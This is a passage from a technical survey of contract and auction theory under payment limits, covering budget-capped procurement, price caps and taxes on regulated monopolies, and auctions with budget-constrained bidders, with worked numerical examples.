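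This depends on the cost having the form θΓ(x). For a general cost function, the cut-off condition sets F/f equal to the marginal cost divided by the rate at which marginal cost rises with θ. When the cost is θΓ(x), this ratio is θ. If every firm's cost is θx² + x³, the ratio is θ + 1.5x, which rises with output, and a larger fund can then enlarge the pooled range. If the cost is instead θx² + x, the ratio is θ + 1/(2x), and a larger fund can shrink the range.

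The difference from Gautier and Mitra's result comes from the value of unspent money. Immorlica and colleagues extend their model to a buyer for whom each unspent unit is worth k, such as a government that can spend what remains on carbon offsets. In terms of the regulator's value function S, the cut-off then satisfies

F(θ̂)/(θ̂f(θ̂)) = 1 − kθ̂/S′(q̂),

where q̂ is the pooled quantity. When k is zero, the last term disappears and the fund has no effect on the cut-off. When k is positive, a larger fund raises q̂ and lowers S′(q̂). The right-hand side falls, and so does the cut-off. Gautier and Mitra's regulator has k = 1.

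In the numerical example, a fund of T with money worth k leads to the same pooling as a fund of k²T with money worth 1. The table shows the share of types that the regulator pools.

| Fund | k = 1 | k = 1/2 | k = 1/4 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 100% |

Complete pooling is optimal whenever the fund is at most 1/(8k²), a limit that grows without bound as k approaches zero. So an agency that must return unspent money and gets no credit for doing so has much less reason to screen its suppliers than one that can spend the money elsewhere.

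Immorlica and colleagues find that a higher k also leads the buyer to order more from the firms that receive the whole fund and less from the others. With a fund of 0.5, raising k from 1/2 to 1 increases the lowest-cost firm's order from 0.25 to 0.287 and cuts the highest-cost firm's from 0.25 to 0.102.

### A budget that must hold only on average

Pooling of the most efficient types depends on the limit applying to each payment. Immorlica and colleagues find that this pooling disappears if T limits only the average payment, even though the buyer still has no other use for the money. An average limit again works like a single price, λ, on all payments, so the buyer sets S′(q) = λ(θ + F/f).

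With costs uniform between 1 and 2 and Γ(x) = x², the change takes the buyer from complete pooling to complete separation. The lowest-cost firm receives about 2.4 times the average payment and the highest-cost firm about 0.4 times. Expected output rises by only about 5%, from 0.71√T to 0.74√T, even though the contracts are very different. This gain is available only to a buyer that can pay more than T on some contracts, which a donor with a single pledge and a single manufacturer cannot do.

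### Competition between suppliers

Competition can also make separation worthwhile. Immorlica and colleagues consider N firms with independently drawn costs. The buyer contracts with the lowest-cost firm, on terms that may depend only on that firm's own report. Reporting truthfully must be best for the winner even if it knows it has won. The buyer's problem is then the same as with one firm, except that the distribution of the winner's cost, 1 − (1 − F)^N, replaces F.

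With two or more firms and a finite cost density, the density of the winning cost falls to zero at θ̄, so the test fails and the buyer never pools everyone. The top contract still covers most winners. With two firms and costs uniform between 1 and 2, it covers the 93% of winners whose costs are below √3, or about 1.73. If Γ(x) = x², the buyer's expected output is only about 2% higher than with one firm. With five firms, the cut-off is 1.40 and expected output is about 13% higher than with one.

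These rules are strict, and the buyer can do at least as well if truth-telling only has to be a firm's best choice on average, given what it believes about its rivals. Under the best contract, a higher-cost firm can then produce more than a lower-cost one. Immorlica and colleagues compute an example with two firms and a fund of 3, where producing x costs a firm x², 2x² or 3x². In it, 80% of firms have the highest cost, 14% the lowest and 6% the middle one. The lowest-cost firm produces 1.46, the middle one 0.69 and the highest-cost one 1.

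Output rises from the middle type to the highest-cost type, which would be impossible with a single firm. Incentive compatibility now applies to expected work, which is the chance of winning times x². If ties are broken evenly, the middle type wins with probability 0.83 and the highest-cost type with probability 0.4, so the buyer still pools them in the sense that both have expected work of 0.40. The buyer reduces the output of the middle type, which has neither low costs nor a high probability, because a smaller order from that type lowers the most efficient type's rent.

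### Constraints that mix quantity and payment

Many limits on contracts involve both the payment and what the buyer gets for it. Simons (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under General Mixed Constraints*, returns to a buyer that values unspent money and adds a constraint that must hold for every type:

a₁W(q) − a₂t + a₃ ≥ 0.

W is a measure of what the firm delivers, such as its quality, and a₁ and a₂ are nonnegative. Setting a₁ = 0 gives a payment cap, and setting a₂ = 0 gives a minimum standard. If W equals S and a₁ = a₂ = 1, the constraint guarantees the buyer a minimum net payoff on every contract.

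Suppose the constraint holds with equality over a range of costs. Its left-hand side is then constant, so a₁W′(q)q′ − a₂t′ = 0. Incentive compatibility requires t′ = θq′, as before. Substituting gives

q′(θ)(a₁W′(q(θ)) − a₂θ) = 0.

Either the quantity is constant or the bracket is zero throughout the range. With a payment cap, the bracket is never zero, so the quantity is constant, as found earlier. With a mixed constraint, the quantity could in principle fall as cost rises, following W′(q) = a₂θ/a₁.

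Simons gives two reasons for ruling out that path. The first is that the path would also have to satisfy the buyer's optimality condition, which would be an unlikely coincidence between unrelated functions. This is not convincing on its own, because the buyer's condition includes Ψ, the sum of the multipliers on the constraint for all lower costs, and Ψ can adjust along the range. The second reason is stronger. If S″/W″ is below 2a₁/a₂ and the density never rises with cost, staying on the path would require a negative multiplier, which is impossible. So pooling follows from this curvature condition and not from the form of the constraint alone.

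Where the constraint does not bind, the buyer follows a modified Baron and Myerson rule:

S′(q) = θ + (F(θ) + a₂Ψ)/f(θ).

Simons shows that the quantity never jumps and that only four patterns are possible:

- The constraint never binds, and the buyer uses the Baron and Myerson schedule.
- It binds for the most efficient types, and the buyer pools them, as under a payment cap.
- It binds for the least efficient types. The buyer pools them and leaves the quantities of the others unchanged.
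- It binds at both ends, with separated types in between.

A pooled range cannot have separated types on both sides. If it did, the modified rule would have to give the same quantity at both ends of the range. But θ and Ψ are both larger at the upper end, so the rule gives a smaller quantity there.

These results assume that S is strictly concave, that W is increasing and concave, and that the first unit is extremely valuable. They also assume that the right-hand side of the modified rule never falls with cost, however large Ψ is, which requires a density that never rises with cost. If the density does rise somewhere, the buyer may also need to iron the schedule, a case Simons leaves aside.

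One can predict the pattern by checking where the Baron and Myerson schedule would violate the constraint. In the numerical example, a minimum quantity of 0.2 makes all firms with costs above 1.62 produce 0.2.

By this check, Simons's paper misclassifies one earlier result. It compares the payment cap to L. Thomas's 2002 model of pricing for buyers with limited budgets, and groups that model with those in which the least efficient types share a contract. Thomas's model has pooling "at the top", where the top types are the buyers who purchase and pay the most. In Simons's model, the lowest-cost firms receive the largest payments, so a cap pools the most efficient types, as Gautier and Mitra found.

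When payments have a floor, a₂ is negative, and the quantity must again be constant wherever the constraint binds, because the equation for q′ still applies and its bracket is now positive. Simons mistakenly says that the quantity falls strictly with cost there.

### Contracts that are hard to enforce

Weak enforcement can limit payments even when the buyer has plenty of money. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2017), in *Optimal stationary contract with two-sided imperfect enforcement and persistent adverse selection*, study a buyer and a seller who trade repeatedly on the same terms, where either can break the contract. Only the seller knows its cost, which never changes. In the best such contract, the most efficient sellers all produce the same output for the same payment, and the others produce less than in the Baron and Myerson schedule.

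The buyer's side shows where the constraint comes from. A buyer that has received the goods can refuse to pay t. It then pays a penalty M and loses S(q) − t in every later period. If it values a payoff one period later at δ times its present value, paying is worthwhile when

t ≤ M + (δ/(1 − δ))(S(q) − t).

Rearranging this gives δS(q) − t + (1 − δ)M ≥ 0, the form used in *Existence and continuity of the optimal contract in adverse selection models* by Semenov (2014), who now publishes as Simons. It is a mixed constraint with W = S, a₁ = δ and a₂ = 1.

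The curvature condition becomes δ > 1/2, as the case of a uniform density f illustrates. If the quantity followed the path δS′(q) = θ, the modified rule would require Ψ to equal θf(1 − δ)/δ − F(θ). The slope of this expression is f(1 − 2δ)/δ, which is negative when δ > 1/2, so Ψ would have to fall as θ rises. Ψ cannot fall because it is a running total of nonnegative multipliers, so the quantity cannot follow this path.

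With the main example's numbers and no penalty, the buyer can use the Baron and Myerson schedule only if δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, the optimal contract pools firms with costs below about 1.09. Each of these firms produces 0.68 units for a payment of 0.99, while under the Baron and Myerson schedule the lowest-cost firm would produce 1 unit for 1.33.

*Optimal Stationary Contracts under One-Sided Enforcement and Persistent Adverse Selection* (Martimort and Simons, 2026) considers a seller that is paid in advance and can leave without delivering. The most profitable way to cheat is to claim the lowest cost, collect the largest payment and then pay the penalty Π. If no payment exceeds Π, the seller never gains by cheating. A moderate penalty therefore has the same effect as a cap on payments.

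In their example, costs are uniform between 1 and 2, S(q) = 5q − q²/2 and δ = 0.8. The largest payment in the Baron and Myerson schedule is 7, so a penalty of 7 or more leaves the schedule unchanged. With a penalty of 6, the buyer pools sellers with costs below 4/3. With a penalty of 5.25, the buyer pools half of all types.

If the penalty is lower still, the pooled range stops growing. The buyer makes some payments larger than the penalty and keeps sellers from leaving by making future trade more profitable for them. For each unit by which the largest payment would otherwise exceed the penalty, the buyer must pay every type an extra (1 − δ)/δ per period, which is 0.25 here. Once the shadow price of the cap reaches 0.25, paying this extra amount is cheaper than distorting quantities further. With a penalty of 5, even the highest-cost seller earns a profit of 1/16 in each period.

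## What can a regulator do when it may not subsidise the firm?

In the contracts so far, the buyer could pay the firm, but many regulators pay nothing. The firm's income comes from sales to the public, and the regulator can only set rules for the price. Letting the firm charge customers a fixed access fee would also transfer money to it, but Amador and Bagwell point out that such fees can exclude poorer customers where the regulator wants universal service. They therefore assume that the firm charges a single price per unit, receives no subsidy and pays no tax.

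Suppose consumers buy 1 − p units at price p, and the firm's cost per unit, θ, is uniform between 0 and 0.4. An unregulated firm maximises (p − θ)(1 − p) by charging (1 + θ)/2, which lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The regulator gives profit and consumer surplus equal weight (α = 1), so it wants the price to equal θ. In the Baron and Myerson benchmark it can achieve this with subsidies, and expected total surplus is 0.327, compared with 0.245 when the firm is unregulated.

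### Choosing a list of permitted prices

Without transfers, a direct mechanism only assigns a price to each reported cost. The regulator can get the same result by publishing the list of prices it might assign and letting the firm pick one. Economists call this delegation. Amador and Bagwell trace the idea to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, about a principal who faces a better-informed agent with different preferences. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) characterised the best set of decisions to permit and applied the result to a monopolist with private information.

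The regulator has much less room than it had with transfers. Incentive compatibility still requires t′(θ) = θq′(θ), but the payment t is now the firm's revenue, R(q) = qP(q), where P(q) is the price at which consumers buy q units. The condition becomes

R′(q)q′(θ) = θq′(θ).

Either the quantity is constant or marginal revenue equals marginal cost, as it does for an unregulated monopolist. So wherever the price changes smoothly with cost, the firm is charging its monopoly price. The regulator can move firms away from that price only by pooling them or by leaving gaps in the list of allowed prices, so that the price jumps.

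A price cap permits every price up to some limit. Firms whose monopoly price is below the cap charge their monopoly price. The others, which have higher costs and so want higher prices, pool at the cap. A cap on the regulator's payments pools the low-cost firms instead.

### Firms that can shut down

Alonso and Matouschek assumed that the firm must produce no matter what its cost is. A regulator with equal weights then sets the cap at the average cost of the firms it affects. In the example it affects all firms, so the cap is 0.2. If every firm obeyed, expected surplus would be 0.320, close to the best possible. But firms with costs above 0.2, which make up half of all firms, would lose money on every unit. If they can shut down, they all do, and expected surplus is 0.200, which is worse than with no regulation.

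Amador and Bagwell prove that a cap chosen this way always imposes losses on the highest-cost firms. They therefore add an ex post participation constraint, so that a firm produces only if its revenue covers its costs, including any fixed cost.

In the example, a cap of c shuts out every firm with a cost above c. If c is at most 0.4, expected surplus is

W(c) = (1/0.4) ∫ ½(1 − c)(1 + c − 2θ) dθ = 1.25c(1 − c), with θ running from 0 to c.

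Expected surplus rises with the cap c up to 0.4. Above 0.4 no firm is shut out, so a higher cap only raises prices, and the best cap is therefore 0.4. Every type pools at this cap because every firm's monopoly price is at least 0.5, and the firm with the highest cost just breaks even. Expected surplus is then 0.300, or 92% of what the regulator could achieve with transfers.

### When a cap is the best list

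The regulator could publish a more complicated list, such as one that permits low and high prices but nothing in between. Amador and Bagwell give conditions under which no list does better than a cap.

They fix the highest cost θₜ at which the firm still produces, and look for the best rule under which every firm with a cost up to θₜ produces. Under their conditions, the best rule is a cap at which the firm with cost θₜ just breaks even. Firms with higher costs then prefer to shut down, so the rule is also incentive compatible for them. The regulator therefore only has to choose θₜ.

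The simplest version of their conditions concerns the density of costs and the shape of demand. Let v(q) be consumer surplus when the firm sells q units, and let κ be the smallest value of

1 + v″(q)/(αR″(q)).

A cap is optimal if the density f never falls with cost and κ is at least ½. Since R″ is negative, κ is at least 1 when consumer surplus is concave in quantity, and below 1 when it is convex somewhere.

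Suppose the regulator caps the price and also bans a range of prices below the cap. Among the firms that would have charged the banned prices, those in the lower half of the cost range move down to the bottom of the price range, and those in the upper half move up to the top. If high-cost firms are more common, more firms move up than down. The ban also makes quantities more variable, which lowers average profit but raises average consumer surplus if v is convex.

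With linear demand, v is convex and κ is 1 − 1/(2α), so the condition on κ holds only at α = 1. When α = 1 and costs are uniformly distributed, banning a range of prices has no effect on expected surplus. If the regulator bans prices between 0.5 and 0.6, for example, firms with costs below 0.1 charge 0.5 and those with costs between 0.1 and 0.2 charge 0.6. The gains from the lower prices and the losses from the higher ones cancel exactly. So a cap that leaves some firms free is optimal in this case, but a list of allowed prices with gaps can be just as good.

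For a family of demand functions that includes linear, logarithmic and constant-elasticity demand, Amador and Bagwell replace the two conditions with one:

(2κ − 1)f(θ) + m(θ)f′(θ)/α ≥ 0,

where m(θ) is the firm's monopoly price minus its cost. With constant-elasticity or logarithmic demand, the density may fall with cost as long as it doesn't fall too fast. With linear demand it may never fall, and if α is below 1 it must rise. All these conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives further ones.

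Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, cover a common case that these conditions miss. They assume demand of 1 − p, equal weights, no fixed cost, and costs between 0 and 1 with a single-peaked density. They prove that a cap is still optimal, even though such a density falls beyond its peak. To do this, they convert the regulator's problem into one of deciding how much information to give a decision-maker, which had already been solved.

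Economists usually defend price caps because caps let a firm keep what it saves by cutting its costs. In Amador and Bagwell's model, the firm can't change its costs, and a cap is optimal only because the regulator can't use transfers.

### Should the cap shut out high-cost firms?

A low cap reduces prices at the firms that keep producing but drives others out of the market. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's condition for the best cap p sets these effects equal:

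∫ (p − θ)f(θ) dθ = ½(1 − p)²f(p), with θ running from 2p − 1 to p.

The left-hand side is the gain from lowering the cap slightly. Every firm at the cap sells a little more, and each extra unit is worth p − θ. The right-hand side is the loss from firms with costs just below the old cap, which now shut down. They were making almost no profit, so the loss is the consumer surplus from their sales, ½(1 − p)².

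Now let costs be uniform between 0 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 0.4. For caps between 0.5 and 0.6, the firms at the cap have costs in a range of length 1 − p, and their average markup is half of that. The gain from lowering the cap is therefore ½(1 − p)²f, which equals the loss, so expected surplus is 0.2083 for every cap in this interval. Below 0.5, no firm has a cost low enough to choose a price below the cap, so a lower cap produces gains at fewer firms and the regulator does better by raising it. Above 0.6, no firm is shut out and raising the cap only does harm.

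| Cap | Charge their monopoly price | Pool at the cap | Shut down | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.208 |
| 0.55 | 17% | 75% | 8% | 0.208 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.208 |
| 0.8 (no effect) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.195 |

The regulator is indifferent between caps of 0.5 and 0.6, although they treat firms very differently. But if the density rises even slightly with cost, the best cap is 0.6 and no firm shuts down. If it falls slightly, the best cap is close to 0.5 and about a sixth of firms shut down.

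A fixed cost also breaks the tie. Amador and Bagwell show that with linear demand, uniform costs, equal weights and any positive fixed cost, the best cap is low enough that all producing firms pool at it. Some firms are shut out if the lowest cap that keeps every firm in business would let the lowest-cost firm charge its monopoly price. In the example with a fixed cost of 0.01, the lowest cap that keeps every firm is about 0.627. The best cap is about 0.495, which shuts out the 21% of firms with costs above 0.475. Expected surplus is 0.196 at the best cap and 0.195 at the higher one, so the regulator loses little by keeping every firm. If costs go up only to 0.4, the best cap with the same fixed cost is 0.417, and no firm is shut out.

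Amador and Bagwell find that a regulator that puts less weight α on profit shuts out at least as many firms as one that puts more. With costs between 0 and 0.4, the best cap remains 0.4 as long as α is at least 0.375. At α = 0, the best cap is 1/3, and a sixth of firms shut down.

In other markets exclusion is a mistake. Amador and Bagwell prove that the regulator should keep every firm if the density never falls with cost and consumer surplus is concave in quantity, as it is with constant-elasticity demand. Suppose demand is 1/p², costs are uniform, weights are equal and there is no fixed cost. When a firm at a cap of p shuts down, consumers lose surplus of 1/p. The corresponding gain from lower prices is at most 1/(4p), so lowering the cap far enough to exclude firms loses at least four times as much as it gains. Consumers with this demand still buy at very high prices, so losing the service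 is much worse for them than paying more.

If the service is essential, the regulator may have to keep every firm operating, regardless of the calculation. Under the same sufficient conditions, the best rule is then a price cap at which the highest-cost firm breaks even.

### When the regulator controls only capacity

Some regulators can't set prices either. *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of the merger between Alaska and Hawaiian Airlines. An agreement with the US Department of Transportation requires the combined airline to keep at least 90% of its earlier flights or seats on certain routes for six years. It doesn't cover fares, which are deregulated, or the number of passengers.

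In Zou's model, the firm knows its production cost, pays to install capacity, and then decides how much of it to use. The regulator can restrict capacity but not output, and it can't use transfers. A minimum capacity raises output because the firm ignores the cost of capacity once it is installed. Zou shows that if consumer surplus is concave in quantity and the density of costs doesn't fall too fast as cost rises, a single minimum is optimal and can be set so that every firm participates.

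Low-cost firms choose more than the minimum capacity and are unaffected. The rest install exactly the minimum, so they are pooled in capacity, but they may produce different amounts. Under further conditions, the firms with the highest costs install some capacity they know they will not use. This is wasteful, but if the regulator offered them a smaller capacity, firms that would have used the full minimum could choose it too.

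Even when Zou allows subsidies that depend on capacity, the best policy can still include a minimum capacity common to all firms. The regulator then reimburses low-cost firms for capacity above the minimum, while high-cost firms receive nothing and still leave some of their capacity idle.

### When the regulator may tax the firm

Wei and Zou study a regulator that may tax the firm but not subsidise it. The tax depends on the firm's price, and the regulator returns the revenue to consumers. A tax high enough to stop all sales above some price works as a price cap, so this regulator can do everything the previous one could.

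A tax raises the price consumers pay, and reduces sales, at the firms that pay it. Its benefit is that it makes high prices less attractive to firms with lower costs. For a firm that pays tax or charges its monopoly price, the optimal quantity satisfies

P(q) = θ + (1 − α)F(θ)/f(θ) + Λ(θ)/f(θ),

where P(q) is the price including tax. The first two terms are the Baron and Myerson virtual cost. Λ plays the part of Ψ under a budget cap. It is the sum of the multipliers on the no-subsidy rule for all lower costs, because selling more at cost θ means leaving more profit to every lower-cost firm, and the regulator can't provide that profit with a subsidy.

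The formula also gives Wei and Zou's test for leaving the firm alone. If every firm charges its monopoly price, P(q) − θ is the monopoly markup m(θ), and so

Λ(θ) = m(θ)f(θ) − (1 − α)F(θ).

Like Ψ, Λ can't fall as θ rises. Wei and Zou state that leaving the firm alone is optimal if and only if the right-hand side never falls as θ rises over the costs at which the unregulated firm produces. With demand of 1 − p and uniform costs, the markup is (1 − θ)/2, which falls as cost rises, so the regulator should intervene. With constant elasticity η, the markup is θ/(η − 1), which rises with cost. If costs are uniform between 0 and 1, leaving the firm alone is then optimal exactly when 1/(η − 1) is at least 1 − α. This holds for any α if η is 2, but only for α of at least 0.75 if η is 5.

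The test needs a qualification that Wei and Zou don't state. Their proof sets the profit of the highest-cost producing firm to zero, so it applies only if that firm just breaks even without regulation. Suppose instead demand is 3 − p, costs θ lie between 0 and 1, weights are equal and there is no fixed cost. Monopoly prices then run from 1.5 to 2, and every firm makes a substantial profit. A cap of 1.9 lowers some prices and drives no firm out, so it must be better than no regulation, yet a density proportional to 1/(3 − θ) passes the test.

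### Free, pooled, taxed and excluded firms

When the regulator should intervene, Wei and Zou find that the best policy is often a progressive price cap. The regulator sets a benchmark price and leaves all prices up to it untaxed. Above the benchmark, the tax rises with the price until it stops sales altogether. They prove this for a small fixed cost, a density that never rises with cost, and standard curvature conditions on demand and the density. Firms fall into up to four groups, from the lowest costs to the highest:

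- Free firms charge their monopoly price, which is below the benchmark.
- Pooled firms charge exactly the benchmark.
- Taxed firms charge more than the benchmark, each at a price that depends on its cost.
- Excluded firms produce nothing.

Wei and Zou solve the case of demand 1 − p, equal weights, no fixed cost, and costs uniform between 0 and 1. The benchmark price is 0.464, and firms with costs below 0.196 pool at it. No firm is free to charge the price it prefers, because even the lowest-cost firm would prefer 0.5. Firms with costs between 0.196 and 0.732 pay a tax of p − 0.464 on each unit. The appendix misprints this tax, but it follows from the prices and quantities given there. Firms with higher costs are shut out of the market.

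Each pound that a firm adds to its price above the benchmark therefore adds two pounds to what consumers pay. This encourages firms to keep their prices down, but it doesn't help all consumers. Customers of a taxed firm pay θ + 0.268, which is above the monopoly price if the firm's cost exceeds 0.464. Ignoring their share of the tax revenue, customers of these higher-cost firms would be better off without regulation.

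Free firms appear in another of Wei and Zou's examples, in which costs follow a narrow bell curve around 0.5 and profit has a weight of 0.1. Most firms charge prices near the benchmark, and only those with exceptionally low costs charge less. The cost density rises before it falls, so it does not meet their sufficient conditions, but the policy has the same form.

### What the power to tax restores

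Under a price cap, a firm either charges its monopoly price or pools. A tax lets the regulator separate high-cost firms again, at prices other than their monopoly prices. The tax can also keep some firms in the market that a strict cap would shut out. The table shows the regulator's expected payoff with demand of 1 − p, no fixed cost and uniform costs. In the last column, the regulator puts no weight on profit.

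| The regulator may use | Costs 0 to 0.4, α = 1 | Costs 0 to 0.6, α = 1 | Costs 0 to 1, α = 1 | Costs 0 to 1, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| A price cap | 0.300 | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.074 |
| Taxes | 0.301 | 0.217 | 0.131 | 0.081 |
| Taxes and subsidies | 0.327 | 0.260 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

When costs go up to 0.4, the power to tax adds almost nothing because a cap already works well. The best tax policy lowers the common price from 0.4 to about 0.38 and taxes the 38% of firms with the highest costs. When costs go up to 0.6, the power to tax resolves the dilemma over exclusion. The benchmark is about 0.46, lower than all the caps that tied, but every firm stays in the market. About a third of firms pool, and the rest pay tax.

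When costs range up to 1 and weights are equal, a tax can improve on leaving the firm alone, but a cap can't. The tax recovers about 14% of the difference between the best cap and the benchmark with subsidies, or about 71% when the regulator cares only about consumers.

The weight on profit matters so much because it determines how much the Baron and Myerson schedule relies on subsidies. With equal weights, that schedule sets consumers' prices equal to cost and subsidises every firm with a cost below 1, so a ban on subsidies removes the regulator's main instrument. At α = 0, consumers pay 2θ, and only firms with costs below 1/6 receive a subsidy. Firms with costs between 1/6 and 1/2 pay tax, and those with higher costs are shut out. A regulator limited to taxes can nearly reproduce the upper part of this schedule. Consumers pay 2θ + 0.04 at the taxed firms, and firms with costs above 0.478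 are shut out. The main change is for firms with costs below 0.13, which all charge 0.304 because the regulator can't pay them to charge less.

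## What changes when the agents are short of cash or cannot be made to lose money?

Limits on payments can also come from the agents. A bidder may value a licence at more than it can raise, and a supplier may go bankrupt before paying a large penalty.

### Two bidders with 0.2 each

Suppose a seller auctions one good to two bidders. Their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but neither can pay more than 0.2, and everyone knows this. The seller uses an all-pay auction with no reserve price (minimum bid), in which the higher bid wins and both bidders pay what they bid.

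Without the budgets, a bidder with value v would win with probability v, whenever its rival's value was lower. Incentive compatibility determines its payment as it determined the firm's transfer. The payment is the expected value of what the bidder gets minus its rent:

v·v − ∫ x dx = v²/2, with x running from 0 to v.

This bid is more than 0.2 only for values above √0.4, or about 0.63. If those bidders cut their bids to 0.2, they would tie with each other and win with probability 0.63 + 0.37/2, or about 0.82. But then a bidder with a value of 0.6, who can afford the old bid of 0.18 and wins with probability 0.6, would rather add 0.02 to join the tie and win with probability 0.82.

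As more bidders join, the chance of winning with a bid of 0.2 falls. Joining stops at a cut-off c where a bidder is indifferent. Bidding 0.2 wins with probability c + (1 − c)/2, while bidding just below the tie costs c²/2 and wins with probability c. So

c(1 + c)/2 − 0.2 = c² − c²/2,

which gives c = 0.4. At that value, a bid of 0.08 wins with probability 0.4 and a bid of 0.2 wins with probability 0.7, and both leave the bidder 0.08. Everyone above 0.4 bids the whole budget, and nobody bids between 0.08 and 0.2.

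Maskin (2000), in *Auctions, development, and privatization*, works through the same auction with a budget of 1/4, which gives a cut-off of 1/2. He is interested in privatisation in developing countries, where the entrepreneurs with the best plans may be unable to borrow. The table compares the all-pay auction with the more familiar first-price and second-price auctions when the budget is 0.2. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid.

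| Auction | Share of types that bid 0.2 | Expected value to the winner | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 80% | 0.581 | 0.163 |
| First-price | 75% | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| All-pay | 60% | 0.631 | 0.261 |
| Any of the three, without budgets | none | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The all-pay auction does best because a bidder's incentives depend on its average payment, while the budget limits its largest payment. Charging the same amount whether the bidder wins or loses makes the two equal. Maskin shows that if bidders have the same budget and the same distribution of values, and the seller can't subsidise them, the winner of an all-pay auction values the good at least as much, on average, as the winner of any other auction. If the distributions differ, this is no longer true of the plain all-pay auction.

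Bidders may also be able to borrow at a cost. Baisa and Rabinovich (2016), in *Optimal auctions with endogenous budgets*, find that when bidders decide before bidding how much to borrow, the three auctions keep the same revenue ranking, but bidders are indifferent between them.

### The auction that earns the most

A seller who wants revenue should add a reserve price. Laffont and Robert (1996), in *Optimal auction with financially constrained buyers*, found that with a common, known budget the best auction is an all-pay auction with a suitable reserve. Pai and Vohra (2011), in *Optimal Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders*, restate the result with its conditions. All bidders above a cut-off v̄ pay the whole budget and tie. Below it, the highest value wins, provided that

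v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) + η/f(v) ≥ 0, where η = (1 − F(v̄))²/(v̄f(v̄) + 1 − F(v̄)).

The first two terms are the ordinary virtual value, and η has the same role as Ψ did for a regulator with a capped fund. Giving low-value bidders a higher chance of winning raises the rent of high-value bidders, which lowers their payments and relaxes their budget constraint. The budget therefore leads the seller to serve lower-value bidders, whereas the capped regulator bought less from high-cost firms.

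With two bidders who each have a budget of 0.2, bidders with values above 0.27 take part and those with values above 0.33 tie. The minimum bid is 0.074, compared with 0.25 if bidders had unlimited money, and revenue is 0.2784. If the seller instead accepted only bids of exactly 0.2, everyone who took part would tie and revenue would be 0.2775. Separating the few bidders with values between 0.27 and 0.33 therefore adds only about 0.0009 to revenue.

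The result requires virtual values that rise with v and a density that never rises. Pai and Vohra point out that Laffont and Robert overlooked the condition on the density, as did Maskin. If the density rises somewhere, η/f may fall so fast that the adjusted virtual value falls as v rises over some range, and the seller then has to pool some types in the middle as well.

### Why the smaller of value and budget is not enough

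A seller cannot treat a buyer with a value of 1.5 and a budget of 1 as a buyer with a value of 1. Pai and Vohra show this with two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 2 and who each have a budget of 1. If the seller replaces each value by the smaller of value and budget, half of all types become identical buyers with a value of 1. The best auction for the resulting distribution sells only to buyers with a value of 1. In its all-pay form, each of them pays 0.75, because each wins with probability 0.75, and the seller earns 0.75 in total on average.

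No bidder in this auction spends its whole budget. A bidder with a value of 1.8 could pay more than 0.75 for a better chance of winning, but the auction treats it like a bidder with a value of 1. The budget limits what a bidder can pay, but how much it is willing to pay for a better chance still depends on its true value. By the formula above, the best auction pools only bidders with values above about 1.55 and earns 0.824, close to the 0.833 the seller would earn if budgets were unlimited.

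Che and Gale (2000), in *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer*, make the same point with one buyer. If the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and its budget is 2, the seller does best by charging 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. If instead the value is 2 and the budget is uniform between 0 and 1, the smaller of value and budget has the same distribution as before. But the seller can offer any chance x of getting the good for a payment of 2x. The buyer then spends its whole budget, and the seller earns 1/2 on average.

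### Selling different quantities

*Non-linear pricing with budget constraint* (Thomas, 2002) considers a monopolist that sells different quantities to buyers with a known budget. The cut-off works much as it did in procurement, and the highest-value buyers share a contract. Gautier and Mitra, who adapted Thomas's method, note that some of the buyers who get separate contracts in his model may consume more than they would under complete information, whereas the firms in their own model always produce less.

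Private information can increase the quantity a buyer gets, even if the same budget limit applies under complete information. Suppose a buyer gains vq from q units, v is uniform between 1 and 2, the seller's cost is q²/2 and each buyer's budget is 1. With private information, all buyers with values above 4/3 get 8/9 of a unit and pay 1. A seller who knew that a buyer's value was 4/3 could also charge only 1, but would supply 3/4 of a unit, the least the buyer would accept at that price. With private information, the seller has to leave this buyer a rent. Since the buyer already pays its whole budget, it receives the rent as extra quantity. Buyers just below 4/3 also get more than under complete information. In procurement, by contrast, the rent comes out of the capped payment and leaves less money for output.

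### Budgets the seller cannot see

With one buyer and a known budget, Che and Gale find that the seller should set a single price, the lower of the usual monopoly price and the budget. Everyone who buys gets the same contract, as they would without a budget. This result requires marginal revenue to fall steadily, and another of their examples shows why. The buyer's value is 2 or 5 with equal probability, and its budget may be only 4. A single price of 2 or 4 earns 2 on average. Offering a choice between the good for 4 and a one-third chance of it for 2/3 earns 2⅓. Che and Gale use the example to illustrate uncertain budgets, but the same menu would beat a single price if the budget were known to be 4.

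When the budget is private, the seller generally does better with a schedule that charges more for each additional unit of probability of getting the good. If value and budget are independent and both uniform between 0 and 1, the marginal price rises from 0.38 to 0.50, and getting the good for certain costs 0.43. Buyers with values above 0.5 and budgets below 0.43 spend their whole budget on the best chance they can afford. Each gets the same contract as some buyers with more money and lower values, who could afford a better chance but don't think it is worth the price.

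Most of the benefit comes from selling chances, even at a constant price per unit of probability. In this example, the best take-it-or-leave-it price earns 0.148, a constant price of about 0.42 per unit of probability earns 0.192, and the rising schedule earns 0.193.

*Nonlinear Pricing in Village Economies* takes another approach to hidden budgets. It finds that, under mild conditions, pricing for buyers with different budgets or subsistence needs is equivalent to pricing for buyers with different outside options, a problem economists had already solved.

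Pai and Vohra study auctions in which each bidder's budget is private, independent of its value, and equally likely to be low (L) or high (H). The best auction is again an all-pay auction, but with a modified winning rule. The seller treats every bid from L up to L + δ as a bid of L and draws the winner at random if no one bids more. In equilibrium three groups of bidders tie:

- Low-budget bidders with values above a first cut-off bid L, which is all they have.
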